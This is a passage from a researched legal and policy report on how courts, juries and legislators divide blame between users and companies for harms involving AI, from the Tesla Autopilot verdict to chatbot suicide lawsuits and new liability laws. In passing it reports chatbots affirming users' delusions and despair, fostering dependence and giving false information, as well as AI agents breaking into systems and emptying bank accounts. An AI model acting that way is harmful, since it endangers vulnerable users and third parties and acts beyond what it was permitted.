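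A user's earlier illness does not clear the company of blame either. A company that knows some of its users are suicidal may have a stronger obligation to protect them, and under the Path Model that would increase the blame it deserves. But readers may not reason this way. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors put part of the fault on victims who had ignored warnings, and some blamed the victims more once they could no longer blame the AI system. If journalists describe a person's history without explaining what the company could have done about it, readers may conclude that the death was the victim's own fault or the family's.

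## How do courts and juries divide fault between users and companies?

Courts have rarely had to divide fault between the user of an AI system and the company behind it. In the clearest case so far, a jury put two-thirds of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver and one-third on Tesla, but its verdict still required Tesla to pay $243 million. No jury appears to have divided the fault for a death linked to a chatbot. In those cases, some families have settled and others are still waiting for a trial.

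### The Autopilot verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

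Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also said the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

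Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the victims' total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its share. The jury also assigned a share to McGee, even though he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fault | 67% | 33% |
| Matching part of the compensation | About $86 million | About $43 million |
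| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |
| Amount owed under the verdict | Nothing | About $243 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant, so they don't follow the division of fault. The jury could not punish McGee, the driver, because he was not on trial. It assigned him twice as much fault as the company but awarded damages only against the company. Neither the percentages nor the money reliably measures how much blame the jurors thought each deserved.

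Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the victims' lawyers had inflamed the jury with evidence about other crashes, Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, and Tesla's handling of data from McGee's car. Tesla was describing roughly what Alicke calls blame validation, in which people who dislike someone interpret the evidence in ways that support blaming them. The verdict gives this argument some support, because the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. But a jury determined to blame Tesla probably would not have put two-thirds of the fault on McGee.

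The evidence about Tesla's handling of the crash data may also have been fair. Tesla said in its motion that the judge had found no bad faith, but Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla and want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. Tesla argues that the US Constitution doesn't allow punitive damages greater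 than that compensation.

| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Verdict upheld in full | About $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's compensation | About $170 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as the compensation | About $85 million |
| No punitive damages | About $43 million |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing |

The fault percentages would be the same in the first four outcomes, so most of the money at stake in the appeal depends on how severely the law allows a jury to punish Tesla.

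### The misuse defence

Tesla mainly argued that McGee had misused the car, and wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

A company that blames misuse may argue that its product was not defective because it was reasonably safe when used properly. It may also argue that the misuse was the only cause of the harm, so a defect would have made no difference. Either argument would have cleared Tesla completely if the jury had accepted it. A company can also accept part of the fault but argue that the user deserves a larger share. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, which saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation. Blaming him helped the company, though much less than it had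 hoped.

Whether misuse excuses a company depends heavily on whether the company should have expected it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests Florida courts use to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could have predicted. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

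Distracted driving is foreseeable, and may be more so in a car that steers itself, because the driver's attention tends to drift. The victims' lawyers proposed three alternative designs that might have prevented the crash: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that checked whether the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The Chamber replies that none of these designs was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the product was made. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. That objection is reasonable for the braking system but weaker for the other two designs, which would mainly have stopped people from using Autopilot in ways Tesla told them not to. Industry custom isn't conclusive, because a whole industry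 can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Tesla had more success blaming the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which ended in 2023. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. That driver was on the plaintiffs' side of the case, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

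The two trials had different evidence, so comparing them can't show that the victims' innocence explains the different outcomes. But the law would have treated a driver differently even if the jury had not. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would receive nothing. A company could therefore make the same mistake in two crashes and pay a large award only when the person who died was not its customer.

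### Air Canada's chatbot

In a much smaller case, Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and then applied, but the airline did not accept applications made after booking. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

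In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a summary that people often describe as the airline's own claim.

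The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have followed the link, since customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and did not reduce the damages for any fault by Moffatt.

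If jurors treated an AI system's conduct as the deployer's, the system would have no separate share of blame for them to shift to the victim or the user. But the tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not just because the chatbot was wrong.

Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, thinks the airline might have contested that finding. It did not tell the tribunal how it had developed or tested the chatbot, and apparently did not rely on any website terms disclaiming liability for mistakes. A company that could show careful testing and a prominent warning would have a better defence.

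Sookman also notes a report that Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. If so, the case applies an old rule about automated systems and reveals little about generative AI. In 1972, for example, an American court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Families who sue over deaths linked to chatbots rely heavily on product liability. For those claims, they have to show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective or the company failed to warn of its dangers, and that the defect or missing warning caused the death. They usually also claim negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, whether or not the chatbot is a product.

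*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, produced an early ruling on these questions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. A judge considering such a request has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only which claims could continue.

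Product liability developed for physical goods, and courts don't normally treat ideas or words as products. If a reader acts on a dangerous idea in a novel, the novel isn't a defective product. Conway therefore separated the app's design from what its characters said. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that even if conversations harmed Setzer, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This allowed Garcia to sue over design choices such as the lack of an age check, but not over ideas expressed in the app.

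In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman says there is no real distinction between an app's defects and its expression, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He thinks that an app's design is itself a form of expression, and that a court can't call an app defective for lacking an age check if the Constitution forbids the government from requiring one.

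His objection seems weakest for age checks, because a court can describe them without mentioning any conversation. It is stronger for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. A developer can increase or reduce this tendency in training, so it looks like a design choice, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot says. Many of the claims against OpenAI concern tendencies like this, so Conway's distinction may be hardest to apply to those claims.

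The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the whole case. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Goldman finds it obvious that words strung together are speech. Even if he is right, courts would have to decide how far the amendment protects a company whose product contributes to a death.

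Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, although Google did not run the app. Garcia alleged that Google employees had built the underlying model, and that Google had refused in 2021, because of its safety policies, to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers. Conway thought these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman replies that the companies may have fixed the problems after 2021, and Google could have argued this later. He also worries that model suppliers could become liable for whatever other businesses do with their models. Such liability would let harmed users sue an additional company, possibly a much richer one.

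The defendants agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before a jury had tested any of these claims. ABC 17 News reports that they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. A settlement can compensate a family without anyone deciding who was at fault. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's decision about unproven allegations, and other courts may follow or ignore it.

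### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The maker of a defective product is liable only if the defect contributed to the harm. This is difficult to prove after a suicide, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between someone's earlier carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital may have towards a patient.

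Adam Raine's parents have to overcome this problem in their lawsuit against OpenAI. In November 2025, lawyers for other plaintiffs asked California's courts to coordinate the Raines' case with seven others. According to their request, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs in all eight cases allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn users, and designed it in ways that made users psychologically dependent. The features they blame include its memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, tendency to affirm users' emotions, and constant prompts to continue the conversation.

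This theory would make the final act part of the harm the defect caused. If a chatbot isolated a user and reinforced his despair, his decision to die was not wholly independent of the chatbot. The theory also shifts attention from single messages to choices OpenAI made long before Adam's last conversation.

In its defence, OpenAI argues that Adam misused the chatbot, that he had earlier suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot referred him to help more than 100 times. Each argument concerns a different part of his parents' case.

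The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts concerns causation, and it would defeat the claim if Adam would have died in the same way without ChatGPT. But a death can have more than one cause, and someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years may still die because something made those thoughts worse. His history may also count against OpenAI if he described it to the chatbot, because the company's system then had information about the danger he was in.

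The 100 referrals suggest that OpenAI had built in a safeguard that often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected a risk and continued the conversation. A jury would need to know what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals and whether ending the conversation or alerting someone would have been a reasonable alternative design.

Misuse seems a weaker defence for OpenAI than it was for Tesla. McGee looked away from the road while driving, and anyone can see that this may kill someone. The danger of a conversation is much less obvious, especially to a distressed 16-year-old. OpenAI could also foresee that some of its users would be suicidal, since it made the chatbot refer them to help. The defence would be stronger if Adam had deliberately got round safeguards that worked for most people. Even then, his parents could argue that teenagers can be expected to try this.

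Parents may also say that a warning would have let them intervene. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son Sewell off Character.AI if she had known its dangers. She and Sewell's father had noticed his decline, taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone. The therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. A jury that accepted this account would find it difficult to fault the parents for missing a danger that a professional had also missed.

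First County Bank is suing OpenAI for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT had agreed with his delusions about her. As in the Autopilot crash, a user harmed someone who wasn't using the product. A jury could assign the son most of the fault and still make OpenAI pay for its own share. But the son killed his mother intentionally, whereas McGee was careless, and courts are more willing to treat an intentional crime as breaking the causal link between a company's conduct and the harm.

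### Lawsuits against OpenAI in December 2026

On 3 February 2026, a judge at the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request to coordinate the cases. By then there were 12, up from eight. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, such as what documents OpenAI has to hand over, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported coordination, but Adam's father and First County Bank opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned.

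The Judicial Council of California then placed the cases in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Of the seven lawsuits whose plaintiffs originally asked for coordination, four concern people who died, and users brought the other three over harm to themselves. The proceeding reportedly had 33 cases by 1 December 2026.

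State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, eight more states on 14 October, and Oregon in November. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight October lawsuits were filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. In them, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe and trustworthy when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

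The states mention suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and even poor tax advice as examples of harm. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it gave its app, as evidence that the company only appeared to take safety seriously.

A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers generally doesn't have to prove that the deception killed a particular person, so the misuse defence is less useful to OpenAI. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and knew it wasn't, the statement was misleading however any one teenager used the chatbot. The states still have to prove that the safety claims were misleading, and a company can respond that general statements about trustworthiness are opinions or that its safeguards were reasonable.

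Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the October lawsuits cite the break-in at Hugging Face. No customer took part in the break-in, so OpenAI cannot blame a user for it.

### Comparing the cases with the experiments

Companies describe their AI systems as more or less independent depending on which helps them. Tesla stressed that McGee was in control of the car, while the victims' lawyers stressed marketing that implied the car could drive itself. Air Canada, by contrast, treated its chatbot as something it was not responsible for.

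The experiments suggest that Tesla chose the better approach. People blamed drivers less when cars were more autonomous, and they put much of the blame for crashes by fully autonomous cars on the manufacturer. Before the Miami trial, Marquette University Law School suggested that jurors might be more willing to blame the designers of a system marketed as autonomous. The verdict is consistent with this, but the jury may simply have thought that Tesla monitored its drivers badly.

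The jury's percentages also resemble the results for cars in which a human and a machine share control. In Awad and colleagues' first study, participants rated the human at 73 and the machine at 57 when the machine drove, the human was the back-up, and both made mistakes. Converted to shares of 100, these ratings are 56 and 44, compared with the jury's 67 and 33, so the human got more in both cases. The similarity is suggestive at best, because participants rated the machine and not its maker, they read a short story instead of hearing a trial, and the human in the story had not been looking for a phone.

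Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer about equally whether it had ignored test results or tested too little, but in court, evidence that a company knew about a danger can matter a great deal. Tesla wrote that punitive damages in Florida require reckless disregard for human life, and the Miami plaintiffs used evidence of earlier crashes to argue that Tesla had shown such disregard. A company that tested too little might be negligent and owe compensation, but plaintiffs would find it harder to justify punitive damages unless it had deliberately avoided learning about the danger.

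Jurors may still reason as the participants did. The judge tells jurors that knowledge matters, and Carro and Lagnado asked about blame, not punishment.

Victim blame could hurt the families' cases. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors put fault on victims who had ignored warnings, and real jurors might see Adam Raine the same way because of OpenAI's 100 referrals. But the experiments described adults with losses of $100,000, not a teenager who died. Jurors may be reluctant to assign a percentage of fault to a dead child, and a company's lawyers may be reluctant to ask for one. California also reduces an award by the victim's share of fault instead of cancelling it once that share reaches a threshold, so victim blame would cost the Raines less there than in most states.

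The verdicts are a poor sample of what juries would decide, because most lawsuits never reach a jury. A company has more reason to settle when the evidence is damaging or the victim is sympathetic, as the defendants in Garcia's case against Character.AI may have done. The cases that remain could make juries look more lenient towards companies than they are. But plaintiffs' lawyers are unlikely to take weak cases, which would make juries look harsher.

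The Miami verdict also doesn't show how the jurors viewed Autopilot itself, because they could divide the fault only between McGee and Tesla. A juror who thought the car should have stopped might have blamed Tesla, or might have blamed McGee for not watching the car. Interviews with jurors, like those Hans conducted after lawsuits against businesses, could reveal which.

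## Has public blame shaped the law?

Legislators can change the rules that courts use to divide fault. Public blame seems to influence which harms they address more than which rules they write. The clearest example is California's companion chatbot law, whose author cited a teenager's death. Other laws on who is responsible for AI were shaped more by social media regulation, business complaints or disputes that had little to do with AI.

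### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or organisations.

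AB 316 prevents fault from being assigned to the AI, but it doesn't assign the AI's share to the company. In the bank theft, the developer could not defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the theft, so AB 316 does not close a responsibility gap. That defense is close to Matthias's argument about learning systems. The developer could also argue that the user should have watched the agent. Jurors who accepted that might shift blame to the user, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did.

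TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to spell out which defences and evidence would still be allowed, and the Assembly then approved it 78 to 0, as LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their case.

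### Duties for companion chatbots

SB 243, which California's governor signed on the same day as AB 316, imposes duties on companies. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), anyone who offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

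Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In terms of the Path Model of Blame, the law defines some of the company's obligations in advance. A family would still have to prove that the violation led to the injury, and the company could point to other causes. The law doesn't address the fault of users or parents. It also leaves other claims intact, so a company that follows it can still be sued for negligence.

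The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes chatbots used only for customer service or productivity, as well as some voice assistants and video-game characters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may be unsure whether the law covers more general-purpose chatbots. This matters because several of the best-known deaths involved ChatGPT, which many people use for work or homework.

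### Colorado's division between developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made from January 2027 about things like jobs, housing, loans and health care. If software materially influences such a decision and the result is illegal discrimination, using the software is not a defence, and courts must divide responsibility between the software's developer and its deployer, such as an employer or a bank, according to their relative fault.

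The law creates no new joint and several liability. Suppose a rejected borrower loses $100,000, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the bank and 40% on the developer. If the bank has no money and existing law doesn't make the developer pay the bank's share, the borrower receives $40,000. The law also adds no new way to reduce the award for the borrower's own fault.

Under these Colorado rules, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. This turns a version of the misuse defence into a fixed rule. In a Florida product case, by contrast, a company may be liable for misuse it should have expected. Colorado also bars contracts that make a deployer pay for the developer's own discrimination, or a developer pay for the deployer's, except when the deployer used the software in an unintended way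 and the developer had met its disclosure duties.

### Software as a product in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. Victims must normally prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

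The directive puts more of the cost on companies than the American rules do. It applies joint and several liability to companies responsible for the same damage. A victim's own carelessness may reduce what a company owes them, but someone else's carelessness does not. If this rule had applied to the Autopilot crash in Key Largo and the court had found the car defective, the driver's 67% share of the blame would not have reduced what Tesla owed. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed about $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million.

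But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it probably wouldn't help the owners of the emptied bank accounts. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, including from Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, after incidents involving AI agents.

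### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have ruled out treating AI systems as legal persons. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare that AI systems are not sentient. AI systems already had no share of legal fault, and these measures keep it that way. Their main purpose is to stop companies from one day creating an AI "person" with no money and letting it take the blame.

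Bans on AI personhood might inadvertently make it harder to hold deployers liable for harm. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a legal wrong. If an AI system has no legal duties, it can't break any, and courts may struggle to hold its deployer liable in the same way. LawAI therefore argues for giving AI agents duties. Legislators could probably do this without giving them rights or property, but a broadly worded ban on personhood might discourage courts from trying to impose such duties.

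### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main federal liability proposals by early December 2026. They differ sharply over who should answer for a harm.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would answer for a harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Senators Durbin (Democrat) and Hawley (Republican) | Mainly developers, as makers of a product |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Senator Lummis (Republican) | Professionals who rely on AI, if the developer made the required disclosures |
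| Trump America AI Act, draft of March 2026 | Senator Blackburn (Republican) | Developers and deployers that fail to prevent foreseeable harm |
| CLAIM Act, draft of October 2026 | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Developers, through easier lawsuits by third parties |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Developers, for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

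The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Senator Josh Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. Parents can already sue the maker of such a car.

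The SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The bank theft fits that description. If courts applied the rule without asking whether the developer had been careless, account holders could recover their money even when nobody deserved blame. The rule fits the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine less well, because both were users, not third parties.

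Two other bills on frontier AI, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones. Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model state bill that would treat the most advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. The institute argues that current rules put liability on businesses with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. A second model bill from the institute would impose strict liability and void contracts that make other businesses cover a developer's costs.

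### Proposals to limit liability

The RISE Act would give some developers immunity from civil lawsuits, though Lummis denies that this is blanket immunity. PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes her as saying that developers would have to publish their models' specifications, so that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers could choose their tools sensibly and remain "ultimately responsible" for their advice. That is reasonable when a lawyer can check whether a court case exists, but less fair to a doctor who can't see why a system missed a tumour. She may learn from the specifications that a model makes mistakes and still be unable to spot one, which could put her in the moral crumple zone.

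A California proposal from 2025, SB 813, would have given AI developers a milder form of protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer was not liable if a private body approved by the state had certified its system, though a victim could have tried to prove otherwise. This would have rewarded companies for submitting to outside checks, but its value to the public would have depended on how strict the certifiers were.

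Congress could also limit developers' exposure indirectly, by overriding state laws. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft included a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models and would have required large developers to plan for risks and report serious incidents. According to DLA Piper (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. None of the three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss would override stronger state laws.

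### What moved legislators

Showing that blame shaped a law requires evidence that the harm came first, that legislators knew about it, and that they would otherwise have written a different law or none. The third is the hardest to show, because politicians can cite a tragedy to promote a bill they already wanted.

SB 243 meets the first two conditions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing in April 2025, names Sewell and cites recent suicides as a reason for urgency. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said that the death in Florida had made the danger to children clear. Adam Raine's death can't have prompted the bill, because he died after that hearing. His parents sued after the Senate had passed the bill by 28 votes to 5, although their lawsuit may have helped it through its final stages.

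SB 243 draws heavily on social media regulation. The April version required companies to take steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to keep chatting. As background, the committee listed two earlier California laws that courts had blocked, one on addictive social media feeds and one on designing online services for children.

The July version of the bill still included a rule on rewards and a requirement for independent audits, but the final act has neither. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had opposed the bill, and the committee had raised concerns about free speech. Lobbying, legal caution or both could explain the cuts. Sewell's death probably helped put chatbots on the agenda, but anger over it did not keep these provisions in the bill.

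The AI LEAD Act also followed a public expression of blame. On 16 September 2025, Matt Raine and Megan Garcia testified about their sons' deaths to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. He and Durbin introduced the bill two weeks later, and Hawley promoted it as a way for parents to sue. The hearing may well have affected the bill's timing and how it was promoted. It explains the rules themselves less well, since Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces them partly to a much older model law on defective products.

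AB 316 was mainly a precaution. The fear that companies would escape blame influenced it more than any particular harm did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and its one example of an attempt was the Air Canada case. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's two sponsors, warned that "Big Social" might spend decades developing such arguments.

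In Colorado, pressure from business explains the 2026 act better than public blame does. The act replaced a stricter 2024 law that had never taken effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and critics of the cost, during which technology companies warned that the old law would drive business away. xAI also challenged the old law in court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked it on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

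On 29 May, the governor signed a separate Chatbot Safety Act, according to Davis Polk (2026). Within about two weeks, Colorado had weakened its rules on discrimination by software and added rules on chatbots. This fits Bigman and colleagues' finding that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. But two laws in one state are weak evidence, and the 2024 law shows that legislators sometimes act against discrimination without a famous victim.

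Deaths linked to chatbots can't have prompted the EU directive or Idaho's ban on AI personhood. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed the directive to update rules from 1985. Idaho's ban also dates from 2022, and it covers animals and parts of the natural environment as well as AI. Utah's similar law extends to plants, weather and astronomical objects. Both states were apparently reacting at least partly to campaigns for the legal rights of nature.

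Some legislators say they acted because of what AI might do. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the June draft. The later proposals on third parties fit the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere better than they fit the chatbot deaths. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The timing and subject of the proposals suggest that the break-ins influenced them, though Trahan had been working on AI legislation before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins.

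Polls show that the public wants action, but they don't show that politicians responded. In YouGov's August survey, most Britons wanted AI companies to be legally liable for damage. A Transformer poll found that American voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Yet *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found little work on AI bills in early September, when the Senate was in recess and new incidents were still coming to light. Several bills followed in the autumn, so public concern may have had a delayed effect, but none has become law.

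Money may help explain the delay. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and aimed to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations, while groups that favour safety rules had become major funders. Developers also propose laws directly. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to legislators, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the leaked draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

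### Should legislators follow public blame?

One objection is that famous harms draw attention away from larger or less visible ones. A death is easy to understand when there is a grieving parent and a chat log, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. The families suing UnitedHealth say that fewer than 1% of patients appeal a denial of care, and a legislature that waits for complaints would hear from very few of the rest. Maitra and colleagues argue that attention in policy debates is limited, so blaming individual users for AI's harms leaves less of it for structural remedies. Their evidence comes from research on climate change, but the same could happen when legislators concentrate on one company or one kind of chatbot.

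Colorado's 2026 law dropped the old law's requirement that companies assess the impact of their software. Those assessments might have uncovered discrimination before anyone complained. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new liability rules may lead companies to do these assessments anyway. But that incentive depends on victims suspecting discrimination and suing, which they are most likely to do when the harm is already visible.

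Blame also usually comes after a harm. The committee analysis of AB 316 quotes Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, as warning that waiting for concrete harms before regulating the most advanced AI will almost certainly be too late. Trahan's reaction to Mythos suggests that legislators can respond to a danger earlier, but they must decide how much weight to give a harm that may never occur.

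Public blame can reveal harms that regulators missed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), discusses two social media laws, neither of which dealt with a chatbot that forms a relationship with a child. Sewell's death drew attention to that problem, and lawsuits and news reports then brought out other cases. The analysis mentions a woman with schizophrenia who stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT reportedly told her she didn't have the illness. A regulator counting only known types of product failure could easily have overlooked such a case.

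The reply is strongest when legislators use a famous case to find out how common the harm is. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Earlier versions would also have required them to count how often a chatbot raised the subject of suicide. Without that figure, the reports will be hard to interpret, because referrals can rise when more users are in danger or when a company gets better at noticing them.

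## Do blame and lawsuits make developers invest more in safety?

Companies often change their products after the public blames them for a death, but it is hard to show that lawsuits caused the changes or that the changes made anyone safer. In theory, liability makes a company spend more on safety when the company can foresee the harm, victims can sue, and the company has enough money to pay them. In many cases of harm involving AI, at least one of these conditions is missing.

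### When a safeguard pays for itself

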